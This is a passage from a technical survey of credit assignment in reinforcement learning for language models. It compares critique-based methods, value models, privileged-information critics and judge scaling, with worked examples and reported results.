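| Critique-GRPO, step-by-step critique from GPT-4o | 47.1 |

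The content of the critiques accounts for about 2.5 of the 4.4 points gained over the improved GRPO. Telling the model only that its attempt was wrong produced the other 1.9, which must come from extra tries at hard problems and from the changes to the update. When the researchers added the parts of the method one at a time, the revisions added 0.6 points, choosing better revisions added 0.7, and the extra weight on unlikely tokens added 3.1. The extra weight can only help if there are good revisions to apply it to, so the critiques probably contributed more than 0.6 points.

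Almost two-thirds of the 4.4-point gain comes from one test, the 2023 AMC, an American mathematics competition. The version used here has only 40 problems, and the model solved nine more of them. The result would be more convincing if the gain were spread evenly across the tests.

GPT-4o is much stronger than the generator and may have supplied parts of the solutions. That can't explain all of the improvement, because Qwen3-8B also improved when it critiqued its own attempts. It averaged 68.1 with its own critiques, 68.3 with the critiques of the main experiment, and 63.8 after GRPO.

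*Critique-GRPO* also gives a theoretical reason why locating errors should help. If a solution has L steps with S options each, there are S^L possible solutions. A generator that learns only whether the final answer is right may have to try nearly all of them. If a critic always identifies the first wrong step, the generator can fix one step at a time, which takes at most about S × L tries. For six steps with ten options each, that is 60 tries instead of a million. The argument assumes a critic that never makes a mistake, and even GPT-5 is far from that on hard proofs.

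### Training the critic on whether its advice helps

A correct critique may still be useless to the generator that reads it. Singh, Sredharan and colleagues (2026), in *RL with Learnable Textual Feedback*, therefore train the critic on the results of its advice. In their method, Bi-NAC, the generator makes a first attempt, the critic writes feedback on it, and the generator makes a second attempt. The critic sees only the problem and the first attempt, with no reference solution. The main part of its update is

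change in critic ∝ average of [ R(second attempt) × ∇ log π(feedback | problem, first attempt) ]

Feedback that precedes a right answer becomes more likely, whether or not it is true or points to an error. The full update also includes a term that compares the current generator with one fully adapted to this critic. This term steers the critic towards feedback that the current generator can already use. The method is called bilevel because the critic's optimization contains the generator's.

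The generator's update weights the tokens of both attempts by the reward for the second. When a critique leads from a wrong first attempt to a correct second one, the update therefore reinforces the whole first attempt, including its mistakes, along with the correction.

Singh and colleagues tested the method on MATH-500 with two copies of the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2. Without training, the pair solved 35.4% of the problems. Training only the generator, with fixed advice such as to think carefully, raised this to 39.6%. Training both copies raised it to 41.8% without the extra term and 46.6% with it. A single model in both roles did about as well, at 46.8%.

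In the paper's main comparison, the pair scored 46.6% and a single 3-billion-parameter model trained with GRPO scored 41.4%. However, the pair used its critic and a second attempt, while the GRPO model had one attempt. The second attempt added 11.4 points, so the pair's first attempts were right only 35.2% of the time. A 1-billion-parameter generator trained with GRPO scored 36.6%.

Training with the critic thus did not improve the generator's unaided reasoning beyond GRPO. Rewarding failed first attempts for successful second ones may be part of the reason. A fairer comparison is with the generator that also had two attempts but received generic advice, and Bi-NAC beat it by 7.0 points. This is good evidence that a critic can learn to give more useful advice, but weak evidence about credit assignment, because the method measures the effect of a whole critique on a whole attempt.

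Natural Language Actor-Critic, a 2025 method with a similar name, also keeps the critic's evaluation in words instead of reducing it to a score. Words can preserve the reason for an objection, which a score discards. But updating the generator's parameters still requires a number. Bi-NAC gets that number from the result of the second attempt, and feedback about step 3 doesn't give step 3 separate credit.

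### Training towards what the generator would have written

A generator's own probabilities can turn a critique into a number for each token. After an attempt, the generator reads a critique of it and then computes how likely it would have been to write the same tokens with that critique in view. Maniparambil, Rai and colleagues (2026), in *A Privileged Teacher That Only Scores Cannot Search*, call this critique-conditioned self-distillation. The signal for each token is

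Δ = log P(token | problem, critique, text so far) − log P(token | problem, text so far)

Suppose the generator wrote "70" in the double count with a probability of 0.8, and the critique lowers this to 0.1. Then Δ is log(0.1/0.8), or about −2.1, and training makes the token less likely. Where the critique barely changes a token's probability, Δ is near zero.

Earlier versions of self-distillation put a reference solution, instead of a critique, in the generator's context. Maniparambil and colleagues tested whether this produces a useful signal where the reasoning goes wrong. They collected wrong attempts at mathematics problems and at puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. One language model marked the sentences that contained errors, and two others had to confirm each mark.

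The researchers then compared the signal just after the first error with the signal in correct parts of the same attempt. The table gives the differences for Qwen3-1.7B, in standard deviations of the signal in the correct parts. For a useful signal, the "shift" columns should be positive, meaning the model's predictions change more after the error, and the "own token" columns should be negative, meaning the token it wrote becomes less likely.

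| Added to the context | Puzzles, shift | Puzzles, own token | Hard maths, shift | Hard maths, own token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference solution | −0.17 | +0.11 | +0.07 | +0.17 |
| Critique by GPT-5.2 | +0.75 | −0.62 | +0.78 | −0.54 |
| Critique by Qwen3-1.7B itself | +0.16 | −0.07 | +0.18 | −0.07 |

The reference solution gave almost no usable signal at the errors, although GPT-5.2 wrote its critiques from the same reference. According to Maniparambil and colleagues, a model has to search for errors by comparing the attempt with the reference, which it does when it writes a critique but not when it only computes probabilities for existing text.

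Each critique quotes the faulty sentences and gives a reason for every objection. When the researchers removed the reasons, the drop in the written tokens' probability shrank from −0.62 to −0.16 on the puzzles. When the generator was given the full critique, its most likely next word was one that begins a correction, such as "Wait", at 23.9% of the positions examined after errors and 7.7% of those elsewhere.

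In a small experiment, the researchers trained Olmo-3-7B-Instruct for 100 steps on 320 puzzles with four to eight characters and tested it on puzzles with nine to eleven. They applied the signal only to the sentence quoted in the critique and the next 50 tokens, and only where it lowered the probability of what the generator had written.

| Training | Accuracy on larger puzzles |
|---|---|
| GRPO | 50.9% |
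| GRPO with critiques from GPT-5 mini | 56.4% |
| Self-distillation from the reference solution | 56.7% |
| Self-distillation from the reference, plus critiques from GPT-5 mini | 60.6% |
| Self-distillation from the reference, plus the generator's own critiques | 59.3% |

The reference solution was just as useful for training as the critiques, even though its signal doesn't identify which step was wrong. The two gains largely add up, which suggests that critiques supply something different. But every critic in the study could see the reference solution, so the results show that a critique is a good way to pass on privileged information, not that a model can find its own errors unaided.

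The critiques added a modest amount of computation, taking about 6% of the time per training step when the generator wrote its own and about a fifth when GPT-5 mini wrote them. In a second, even smaller experiment, the generator also learned from the method when every attempt failed. The method solved two of three very hard puzzles that GRPO never solved, though the researchers ran each method only once.

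This method also depends on the critic being right about what went wrong. The size of a token's penalty depends on how the critique changes the generator's predictions, not on how the token changed its chance of success. A persuasive but false critique could therefore make a sound step look bad.

### Measuring the effect of a chosen step

As the survey proof described earlier implies, finding out whether an action helped can require going back to the moment before it. Doing this for every step is expensive. Jung, Ramesh and colleagues (2026), in *Targeting Pivotal Decisions for Credit Assignment in Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, use a critic to decide where the measurement is worth its cost. Their method, PROVER, has three stages:

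1. The critic reads a successful attempt and searches the failed attempts at the same task for recurring difficulties. It then picks up to four consecutive turns of the successful attempt that may have made the difference.
2. The researchers restore the environment to its state just before those turns and have the current generator finish the task eight times. They do the same from the state just after them.
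3. If the success rate is higher after the turns than before them, the tokens in those turns receive the difference as a bonus.

The formula is

A = GRPO advantage + max(0, success rate after − success rate before)

The critic's opinion is not used to calculate the credit. If the critic picks an irrelevant segment, the two success rates should be about equal, and the main harm is wasted computation.

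Jung and colleagues trained Qwen3.5 models with 2 and 4 billion parameters on household chores in a text simulation, purchases in a simulated online shop, and questions that require searching a collection of documents. GPT-5.4 mini was the critic for both PROVER and *CriticSearch*. The table gives average success rates.

| Training method | 2 billion parameters | 4 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
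| GRPO | 54.1% | 60.1% |
| GRPO with as many extra attempts as PROVER has continuations | 53.6% | 59.8% |
| Sampled continuations at fixed points in successful attempts | 50.5% | 60.6% |
| *CriticSearch* | 54.3% | 62.3% |
| PROVER | 59.4% | 64.4% |

Extra computation doesn't explain the gain, since GRPO did no better with the additional attempts. Choosing the right segment matters. With randomly chosen segments, the larger generator averaged 59.7%, no better than GRPO. On the search task, 62.5% of the critic's segments showed a positive effect, compared with 19.5% of random ones. A more capable critic, the full GPT-5.4, didn't improve the results.

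PROVER and *CriticSearch* used the same critic, so comparing them is the closest available test of whether measuring a step's effect works better than trusting a critic's label. PROVER did better in five of the six combinations of model and task. The methods also differ in which steps they credit and by how much, so measurement may not explain the whole difference. The reported spreads come from repeating the evaluation three times and don't include variation between training runs.

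PROVER's critic doesn't receive a reference answer, although a successful attempt gives it much of the same information. The continuations increased the number of tokens the generator wrote during training by between 2% and 17%. The harder requirement is an environment that can return to an earlier state, which rules out most live websites.

### The counting problem under CAPO and PROVER

We can now score the failed attempt from the opening section with both methods. PROVER bases its bonus on successful attempts, so the example also needs a successful attempt. Suppose another attempt makes the same first two steps, correctly counts 60 numbers, and gives the correct answer, 40. The correct count raises the chance of success from 0.5 to 0.95.

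*CAPO*'s advantages are calculated for a hypothetical group of ten attempts, each with four steps of equal length. Three attempts succeed without errors, and each of the other seven contains one step that the critic marks as wrong. The PROVER values are calculated as if the critic picks the correct count and the continuations give the exact success rates. The two methods use different scales, so only comparisons within a column are meaningful.

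| Step | True advantage | CAPO | PROVER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed attempt: insight | +0.2 | −0.39 | −0.3 |
| Failed attempt: idle remark | 0 | −0.39 | −0.3 |
| Failed attempt: double count | −0.4 | −1.30 | −0.3 |
| Failed attempt: wrong answer | −0.1 | −0.39 | −0.3 |
| Successful attempt: insight | +0.2 | +1.44 | +0.7 |
| Successful attempt: idle remark | 0 | +1.44 | +0.7 |
| Successful attempt: correct count | +0.45 | +1.44 | +1.15 |
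| Successful attempt: right answer | +0.05 | +1.44 | +0.7 |

*CAPO* singles out the double count in the failed attempt, but it treats all the steps of the successful one alike because none of them is wrong. PROVER gives the correct count in the successful attempt a bonus, but it gives every step of the failed attempt −0.3, as GRPO would. Continuations from before and after the double count would show the drop from 0.5 to 0.1, but PROVER doesn't examine failed attempts, and it discards negative estimates.

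*CAPO* doesn't single out the wrong final answer either. It instructs the critic not to fault a step just for using an earlier wrong result, and the subtraction itself is correct. Most of the blame therefore stays on the double count, which is the actual mistake.

Neither method distinguishes the insight from the idle remark in either attempt. CAPO can't, because both steps are correct. PROVER could if its critic picked the insight, which would then earn an average bonus of 0.2 before PROVER discards negative estimates. But eight continuations give only a rough estimate. If the critic picked the idle remark instead, the estimated success rate would be higher after the remark than before it about 40% of the time by chance. Because PROVER discards only the negative estimates, the remark would earn an average bonus of about 0.1 despite having no effect on success. More continuations would reduce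 this error but take more compute.

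## Can a critic judge reasoning that is not finished?

Sampling continuations can measure the effect of a step, but it takes a lot of compute. An accurate value model would need less compute to credit single steps because it reads only the unfinished text, and training wouldn't always have to wait for an attempt to end. The first value models for language models were inaccurate, and most developers stopped using them. Several papers from 2026 report better ones.

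### Why value models fell out of use

Kazemnejad and colleagues used PPO to train the mathematics model DeepSeekMath 7B and measured how accurately PPO's value model predicted the value of partial solutions. They compared its predictions with estimates of the true values, each based on 256 continuations. The value model often rated hopeless attempts as promising and promising ones as hopeless, and its errors grew as a solution went on. The researchers suspect that it had partly memorised how solutions begin, which helped less with later steps because those vary more.

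Credit assignment depends on comparing alternative steps. For most of training, the value model picked the best of five possible next steps little more often than the 20% expected from guessing.

Explained variance, the usual check on value models, did not reveal the problem. It measures the share of the variation in rewards that the predictions account for, and here it was between 0.7 and 0.9, which normally indicates a good fit. But a value model can score well just by recognising which problems are easy. Suppose a generator solves half of its problems 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time. A value model that distinguished the two kinds of problem, but gave every step of an attempt the same value, would have an explained variance of 0.64.

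The researchers' own method, VinePPO, replaces the value model with estimates from nine sampled continuations at each step. The table shows accuracy on MATH, a set of competition math problems.

| Generator | GRPO | PPO | VinePPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| RhoMath, 1.1 billion parameters | 17.8% | 18.1% | 23.0% |
| DeepSeekMath, 7 billion | 36.4% | 42.8% | 46.0% |

Each VinePPO training step took up to five times as long as a PPO step for the smaller generator and twice as long for the larger. But VinePPO needed far fewer steps, so it reached PPO's best accuracy in a third of the time for the smaller generator and two-thirds of the time for the larger. Even with one continuation per point, the smaller generator's accuracy rose to 19.9%.

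Doubling the length of an attempt roughly quadruples the computation this method needs, because both the number of points to evaluate and the length of each continuation grow with the attempt. *Bringing Value Models Back* estimates that, for attempts of about 2,000 tokens, VinePPO with four continuations per point needs 4.3 times as much computation per training step as PPO.

### Noise at λ = 1, bias at λ = 0

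The harm from a bad estimate depends on PPO's λ setting. At λ = 1, the credit for a step is R − V̂, the final reward minus the value model's estimate before the step. At λ = 0, the credit is the change in the estimate over the step.

Suppose the value model overlooks the double count in the counting problem and returns 0.6 after step 3, where the true value is 0.1. At λ = 0, the double count gets a credit of 0.6 − 0.5 = +0.1 instead of −0.4. Every attempt that contains the mistake gets the same wrong credit, so training makes the mistake more likely. This kind of error is called bias, and collecting more attempts doesn't reduce it.

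At λ = 1, the credit for the double count is R − 0.5, which doesn't use the faulty estimate. The estimate matters only for the next step, whose credit becomes R − 0.6 instead of R − 0.1. That lowers the credit of every possible next step by the same 0.5, and equal pushes on all the alternatives cancel:

Σ π(token) × ∇ log π(token) = ∇ Σ π(token) = ∇ 1 = 0

The error therefore makes single updates noisier without changing their average direction.

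Larger batches of attempts average out noise but not bias. Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, express this as a formula for how closely an update points in the ideal direction:

agreement ≈ c / √(1 + ν/B)

B is the number of attempts per update, ν measures the noise, and c is the agreement that unlimited attempts would give. Bias lowers c. An agreement of 1 means the two directions are the same. The table applies the formula to invented values.

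| Attempts per update | Value model at low λ (c = 0.8, ν = 100) | GRPO (c = 1, ν = 1,000) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.57 | 0.30 |
| 1,500 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| 10,000 | 0.80 | 0.95 |

The same pattern appeared in more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them with language models. On short mathematics problems, GRPO caught up with a version of PPO that relied lightly on its value model at 256 attempts per update, and overtook a version that relied heavily on it at 1,024. On long tasks at a computer terminal, GRPO caught up only at 2,048 attempts, the largest batch tested, though the researchers trained each of these models only once. They conclude that value models are mainly worth using when computing power is limited. Their value models could read information hidden from the generator, such as reference answers, so ordinary value models might lose their advantage at smaller batch sizes.

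Settings between 0 and 1 have to take the length of the attempt into account. The weight of the final reward in a token's credit shrinks by a factor of λ with every later token. At λ = 0.95, a token 100 places from the end gives the final reward a weight of only 0.6%. DeepSeek's comparison of 0.95 with 1.0 therefore tested almost complete reliance on the value model against none beyond the baseline. Venkatraman and colleagues tried a value in between, 0.99989, which leaves the final reward a weight of 40% even 8,192 tokens from the end. It gave significantly higher rewards than λ = 1, which they used in their main experiments. Several teams now calculate λ from the length L of the attempt:

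λ = 1 − 1/(αL)

The final reward then has a weight of about e^(−1/α) in the first token's credit, regardless of the attempt's length. This weight is 8% for α = 0.4 and 51% for α = 1.5.

In *Best Practice Critic Optimization*, Qi, Zhou and Lee (2026) traced some of the problems with value models to avoidable flaws in how developers build them. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter generator on 1,460 problems it could already solve, which a sound method should learn almost perfectly. With λ at 0.99, training was unstable. The value model could return impossible estimates, below 0 or above 1, and it learned partly from its own later predictions instead of from real outcomes. Correcting both flaws made training much more stable. The second flaw had also inflated explained variance, because a value model that learns to match its own predictions scores close to 1 even when those predictions are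 wrong.

### Does a value model need to reason?

*Bringing Value Models Back* found that value models that answer in one pass do not improve reliably with size, and compared them with critics that reason in words first. The generator, Qwen3-8B-Base, stayed fixed, so its true values did not change. The researchers trained critics with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters to predict those values, repeating each setup ten times. They tested the critics on about 14,000 partial solutions, estimating the value of each from 16 continuations.

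The critics that reasoned first were more accurate at every size and improved steadily as they grew. Their accuracy also varied much less from run to run.

The reasoning critic considers how hard the problem is, how able the generator seems, and what progress or errors the partial solution contains. It then gives a whole number from 0 to 10, which the researchers divide by ten. It first learned to imitate reasoning written by GPT-5, then trained by reinforcement learning on real outcomes with the reward

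1 − (outcome − prediction)²

For example, if the critic predicts 0.6 and the attempt succeeds, the reward is 0.84. The critic's expected reward is highest when it predicts the true chance of success.

The researchers also tested whether the critics could pick the best of several possible next segments of a solution, the kind of test that the earlier value models had failed.

| Number of candidates | Guessing | One-pass critic | Reasoning critic |
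|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 60.4% | 71.1% |
| 4 | 25% | 38.8% | 49.2% |
| 8 | 12.5% | 20.4% | 33.2% |

The reasoning critic was clearly better, but it still missed the best of four candidates about half the time. Some of these misses may be ties or near-ties, since the researchers estimated each candidate's true value from only 32 continuations.

Reasoning helped the critic most on unfamiliar material. On problems like those in its training data, the reasoning critic's squared error was 20% lower than the one-pass critic's, compared with 49% lower on a set of graduate-level science questions.

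The paper's explanation comes from complexity theory. A transformer, the design behind most language models, passes its input through a fixed number of layers, so it can do only a limited number of sequential computations in one pass. The problems it can solve in one pass belong to a class called TC⁰. Most theorists believe TC⁰ is smaller than P, the class of problems an ordinary computer can solve in a reasonable number of steps. If they are right, no one-pass critic of practical size can exactly compute certain value functions, those that are as hard to compute as anything in P. Writing out intermediate reasoning lifts this limit because every new token adds another pass.

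This argument has several gaps. The hard value functions come from specially built decision problems, and the chance of finishing a mathematics solution may be much easier to compute. They also describe a perfect decision-maker rather than a particular generator. The proof concerns exact values, but training can use approximate ones. Reasoning removes the limit only if its length can grow with the problem, and this critic could write at most 1,024 tokens. The experiment is better evidence than the theory, although it covers only one generator.

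Better estimates led to modestly better training. The generator averaged 51.90 on six mathematics benchmarks when trained with the reasoning critic, 50.39 with a one-pass critic, and 50.22 with GRPO. The researchers then repeated the one-pass and GRPO training twice more. Over three runs, the one-pass critic averaged 50.85, with a best result of 51.23, and GRPO averaged 49.96. The reasoning critic's lead over the one-pass average is about one point, and all of it comes from the 2024 AIME and the 2023 AMC, which have only 30 and 40 problems.

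The reasoning critic needed 2.1 times as much computation per training step as PPO. The whole run, including the critic's preparation, used about 4.5 times as much computation as GRPO. This is mostly because the critic writes about 300 tokens for every 120 or so that the generator writes. The researchers compared the methods after equal numbers of training steps, so the results don't show what GRPO would have achieved with the same computation.

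Training also used λ = 1, so the critic supplied only a baseline. In one example, the critic's rating of a solution fell from 0.6 to 0.1 after a step that wrongly dismissed a valid answer. At λ = 0, that step would get an advantage of −0.5. At λ = 1, it gets −0.6 before rescaling, but so does every sound step in that solution whose starting value was 0.6, so the update didn't single out the mistake even though the critic had located it.

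### The critic has to know its generator

The value of a partial attempt depends on which model will continue it, so a value model has to learn what its particular generator can do. General ability is a poor substitute for this knowledge. The table, from *Bringing Value Models Back*, gives the mean squared error of several reasoning critics when predicting the success of the 8-billion-parameter generator. For the middle column, the critic's prompt also included the generator's size and average success rate.

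| Critic | Told about the generator | Not told |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, prompted | 0.129 | 0.164 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base, prompted | 0.299 | 0.308 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base, after imitating GPT-5's reasoning | 0.137 | 0.164 |
| The same model, after training on real outcomes | 0.051 | 0.058 |

An error of 0.129 corresponds to a typical miss of about 36 percentage points, and 0.051 to about 23. A perfect critic could still have an error of up to 0.016, because 16 continuations give only an estimate of the true value.

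The much smaller critic had learned from the generator's successes and failures, while GPT-5 had only the partial solution and two facts about the generator. GPT-5 may have been better at the mathematics and still misjudged how well the generator would continue. Squared error doesn't distinguish mistakes about the mathematics from mistakes about the generator. The result is also weak evidence about GPT-5 as a critique model, since finding an error doesn't require predicting what the generator will do next.

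The generator changes during training, so its critic has to adapt. Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *S3AC*, point out that a weak initial generator produces few attempts that are both long and correct. A value model trained only on that generator's attempts therefore sees few examples of what the generator will write once it improves. To address this, they first trained their value model on attempts from models of different strengths, then updated it faster than the generator during reinforcement learning.

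The table compares the results with those of a modern variant of GRPO. The benchmarks differ between generators, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful.

| Generator | GRPO variant | S3AC |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math, 1.5 billion parameters | 42.7 | 43.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 1.5 billion | 29.5 | 31.4 |
| Intern-S2-Preview, 35 billion | 76.4 | 80.5 |
| Intern-S2, 397 billion | 85.1 | 87.3 |

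These value models read the text in one pass, so a critic can be useful without reasoning in words, even for a very large generator. For the three smaller generators, the value model also selected problems of medium difficulty, which may account for part of the gain. It didn't do so for the largest generator, where S3AC led on all five benchmarks. With α = 1.5 in the calculation of λ, the final reward kept at least half of its weight throughout.

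A value model also allows training on one attempt per problem, because the baseline no longer has to come from a group of attempts. In this setting, the 35-billion-parameter generator scored 80.9 with the value model. Two methods without a critic reached 70.4 and 67.4 before their scores began to fall.

### Showing the critic more than the generator sees

Part of the difficulty in judging half a solution is working out where it ought to lead. During training, developers can give the value model this privileged information while hiding it from the generator. The update stays unbiased at λ = 1 if the extra information z is independent of the next token, given the text so far:

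z ⊥ next token | text so far

The value estimate cancels on average, like any other baseline, if it uses only information that doesn't depend on the token being scored. A reference solution meets this condition. So do other attempts at the same problem and their rewards, because the generator wrote those attempts independently. Later tokens of the same attempt don't meet it. A value model that could read the ending would predict the reward exactly, so R − V̂ would be zero for every token and the generator would learn nothing.

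Venkatraman and colleagues tested this with a 4-billion-parameter generator. They gave the value model the right answer for a collection of reasoning puzzles, three other attempts and their rewards for a task about predicting the inputs and outputs of programs, and the solved grid for sudoku. In every case, the generator earned higher rewards than with an ordinary value model or, where they tested it, a group average.

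The gain was largest in sudoku, where an ordinary value model did worse than the group average. To judge a single move, the value model has to work out whether the grid still has a solution, which means solving much of the puzzle. In the program task, the ordinary value model also did slightly worse than the group average, while the one that could read other attempts did better. These results are rewards on training tasks, so they don't show how well the generators would do on new problems. Training with a group average used two to four machines with eight GPUs each, and the value models needed two more.

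For cases without useful privileged information, the same paper proposes a cautious mixture called TETHER:

baseline = (1 − ρ) × average reward of the other attempts + ρ × V̂

Training starts with ρ at 0 and adjusts it to the mixture that best predicts the rewards, so the value model gets more weight only as its predictions prove accurate. TETHER beat the ordinary value model on all four tasks and matched or beat the group average on all but sudoku.

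Qi and colleagues tested on new problems and found that giving the value model privileged information can lead to overfitting. With the small set of 1,460 problems, giving it the reference answers sped up training. The generator's score on the 2025 AIME also rose faster, but peaked earlier and then declined. With about 40,300 problems, the answers improved both training and the AIME score. Official solutions helped modestly, though they were available for fewer than a fifth of these problems. In another task, a judge model graded open-ended answers against a rubric. Giving the value model the rubric made its predictions more accurate but did not improve the generator.

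The full recipe used one attempt per problem and matched or beat a group-based method that had the same total number of attempts, on generators with up to 30 billion parameters. This comparison leaves out the memory and computation the value model needs.

Other attempts at the same problem can be more informative than the answer. *Privy to the Foil* (Liang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) normally gave the value model one successful and one failed attempt, each labelled with its outcome. The table shows a 4-billion-parameter generator's average score on five mathematics competitions.

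| What the value model could read | Average score |
|---|---|
| Only the attempt it was judging | 43.5 |
| Also one successful and one failed attempt, labelled | 50.3 |
| The same two attempts without labels | 44.1 |
| Two attempts with the same outcome | 43.6 |
| The correct final answer | 45.6 |

GRPO scored 45.2, and the best other method without a critic scored 46.2. Almost all of the gain depended on having one example labelled as a success and another labelled as a failure, presumably because the value model could compare the new attempt with both. Much of the gain remained with a far smaller value model.

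The improved value model was good at predicting which attempts would succeed. Near the end of an attempt, it ranked a successful attempt above a failed one about 94% of the time, compared with 78% for the ordinary value model. It was much worse at detecting which steps made the difference. In the two most common types of reasoning step, the correlation between predicted and true changes in value was only about 0.2, and for the ordinary model it was close to zero. The researchers estimated the true changes by sampling, and noise in these estimates lowers both correlations somewhat. Even so, a value model can evidently be accurate about whole attempts and still assign credit poorly.

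*TPPO* (2026) treats tracking these changes as the main difficulty. An ordinary value model estimates the value of each partial attempt separately, so the difference between two estimates contains the errors of both. TPPO's value model instead predicts each change and adds them up. It works in log-odds, log(V / (1 − V)), where the total can be any number without implying a probability below 0 or above 1. In the counting problem, the double count moves the value from 0.5 to 0.1, a change of −2.2 in log-odds. The model still learns only from final outcomes, but the paper reports that it tracks changes in value more accurately than a standard value model.

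### Replacing the final reward with the critic's estimate

All these methods still run every attempt to its end. Wen, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Trust the Critic More*, removed this requirement with AC2, which uses λ = 0 wherever the critic has proved reliable. They trained Qwen3-4B-Thinking, a 4-billion-parameter reasoning model, on about 5,200 olympiad proof problems. The critic shares all the generator's weights and differs only in its prompt. It reads the problem, the partial proof and, if available, an earlier successful proof, and returns a value between 0 and 1 in steps of 0.1.

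Each round of training has five stages:

1. The generator writes one complete attempt at each of 192 problems. These attempts, right or wrong, go into a store that holds the 256 most recent.
2. The procedure draws 192 attempts from the store and cuts each one at a random multiple of 10,000 tokens.
3. The generator writes 16 continuations from each cut. If the critic has passed a reliability test on that problem, each continuation stops after at most 10,000 tokens and the critic estimates the score that the finished proof would get. Otherwise, the continuations run to the end and a separate judge model scores them.
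4. The advantage of a continuation is its score minus the average score of the 16.
5. The critic learns to predict that average from the text before the cut.

Suppose there were only four continuations, with estimates of 0.8, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.2. Their advantages would be +0.3, 0, 0 and −0.3, and every token in a continuation would get that continuation's advantage. If the critic rated all four 0.1 too high, the advantages would not change, so only errors that differ between continuations affect the generator.

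The reliability test uses the gap between the critic's prediction at the cut and the average score of the continuations. A problem passes if it meets three conditions:

- The average gap over all problems in the last five rounds is below 0.20.
- The gap the last time this problem came up was below 0.18.
- The generator has produced at least one successful proof of it.

The continuations still run to the end for a quarter of the problems that pass, so the critic can still be checked against real scores. The share of sampled problems that passed rose to about 70% by round 200.

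The generator trained with AC2 reached a peak average score of 20.57% on 60 olympiad problems, compared with 18.50% for GRPO. It passed GRPO's peak after 90 rounds instead of 120, using 2.5 times less computation to write the attempts. Starting from stored attempts doesn't explain the advantage, because a version of GRPO that did the same but ran every continuation to the end scored well below AC2 for the same computation. When only the best of 16 proofs for each problem was counted, AC2 and GRPO levelled off at about the same score. AC2 may therefore have made the generator more reliable without extending what it can prove.

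The 2.5-fold saving leaves out the computation for the critic, the judge and the parameter updates. The critic writes only a few tokens per verdict, but it has to read the whole partial proof each time. Within the AC2 run, total GPU time rose and fell with the computation for writing attempts, but this doesn't show that the overall saving over GRPO was as large.

Relying on the critic without checking it on each problem hurt the generator's performance. In one test, the researchers dropped this check, so the critic's scores replaced the real ones on every problem once its overall error was low enough. The generator's score fell from 13.56% to 13.10% between rounds 30 and 40. A similar run that kept the check had reached 15.33% by round 40, when only 18% of the sampled problems passed it.

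Shorter continuations failed too. With 2,000 tokens instead of 10,000, the generator did about as well until round 50, then peaked at 16.62% and fell to 13.57% by round 120. Wen and colleagues suggest that longer pieces of reasoning are easier for the critic to judge. A short piece usually changes the chance of success less, so a critic error of the same size can more easily hide the change. But the cuts in this run were also 2,000 tokens apart, so the shorter continuations may not be the only cause.

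The critic was far from exact even on problems that had passed. At round 80, its predictions at the cut missed the true average score by 0.21, slightly more than the test allows, perhaps because a problem can pass on one lucky prediction. Its estimates at the ends of the continuations were more useful. Where it scored all 16 continuations, the average of its estimates missed the true average by 0.11. Advantages based on its estimates had a correlation of 0.39 with those based on real scores. Even a perfect critic would not reach a correlation of 1, because the real score of a single continuation depends partly on chance.

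AC2 is the strongest evidence so far that a critic's estimate can replace the final reward, but the credit it assigns is coarse. A stretch of 10,000 tokens can contain hundreds of steps, and all of them receive the same advantage. The whole counting problem is many times shorter than one stretch, so its steps would all receive the same credit. The reliability test also requires the generator to revisit the same problems repeatedly, so the method doesn't yet work when training uses each problem only once.

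## Must the critic be larger than the generator, or separate from it?

AC2's critic is the same model as its generator with a different prompt, so a useful critic needn't be larger or separate. A critic can also be separate without being larger, if it is a copy of the generator with its own parameters. But in *Bringing Value Models Back*, larger reasoning critics were more accurate, which suggests that size can help. The strong claim for critics also depends on whether extra computation helps more in the critic or in the generator.

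### Do larger judges train better generators?

Creative writing has no answer key, so a generator that trains on it depends entirely on a judge. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, used this task to vary the size of both models. Their judges had 0.6 to 14 billion parameters and their generators 0.6 to 8 billion, all from the Qwen3 family. The experiment had three stages:

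1. A 32-billion-parameter reference judge learned from 21,000 pairs of Reddit stories to pick the one with more votes. It agreed with the votes on 79% of the pairs set aside for testing.
2. Smaller judges learned to reproduce the reference judge's choices on about 21,800 pairs of stories.
3. Each generator wrote two stories per prompt, and a small judge picked the better one. Training then made the preferred story more likely relative to the other.

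The reference judge compared stories from different points in training and from different runs. The researchers turned its choices into Elo ratings, in which a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of comparisons. Some judges gave a verdict directly, and others reasoned in words first. The table shows the average of each run's five highest ratings. The 1,326 is calculated from a reported difference.

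| Generator (parameters) | Judge (parameters) | Direct judge | Reasoning judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 4 billion | 1,467 | 1,326 |
| 4 billion | 8 billion | 1,513 | 1,488 |
| 4 billion | 14 billion | 1,630 | 1,437 |
| 8 billion | 4 billion | 1,645 | 1,402 |

Making the judge larger than the generator still helped. Replacing the 4-billion-parameter direct judge with the 14-billion one raised the generator's rating by 163 points, enough to win about 72% of comparisons. Reasoning judges also helped more when they were larger than the generator, although the 8-billion one did slightly better than the 14-billion one.

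The generator's size mattered at least as much as the judge's. With direct judges, doubling the generator from 4 to 8 billion parameters added 178 points, while doubling the judge added 46. With reasoning judges, doubling the generator added 76 points and doubling the judge added 162. A formula that Raychev and colleagues fitted to all 16 combinations smooths out these differences. It gives 176 points per doubling of the generator and 136 per doubling of the judge for direct judges, and 119 and 116 for reasoning judges.

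These numbers come from one training run per combination, and the researchers changed only one size at a time. The ratings also reflect the reference judge's preferences rather than people's. In one run, 94% of the stories from the highest-rated point in training opened with the same line. Because the judges compare whole stories, the experiment can't show whether a larger critic would be better at finding the step that deserves credit.

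### Is the most accurate judge the best one to train with?

At every size, the reasoning judges agreed with the reference judge more often than the direct judges did on a fixed set of human-written stories. But generators trained with the direct judges were rated higher in seven of eight matched comparisons, with an average lead of 107 points over all eight. In five of the eight, the lead was larger than sampling noise in the comparisons could explain.

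The same thing happened within a single judge's training. A 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge matched the reference on 79.2% of test pairs after 250 updates and on 82.3% after 300, but the earlier version trained the better generator.

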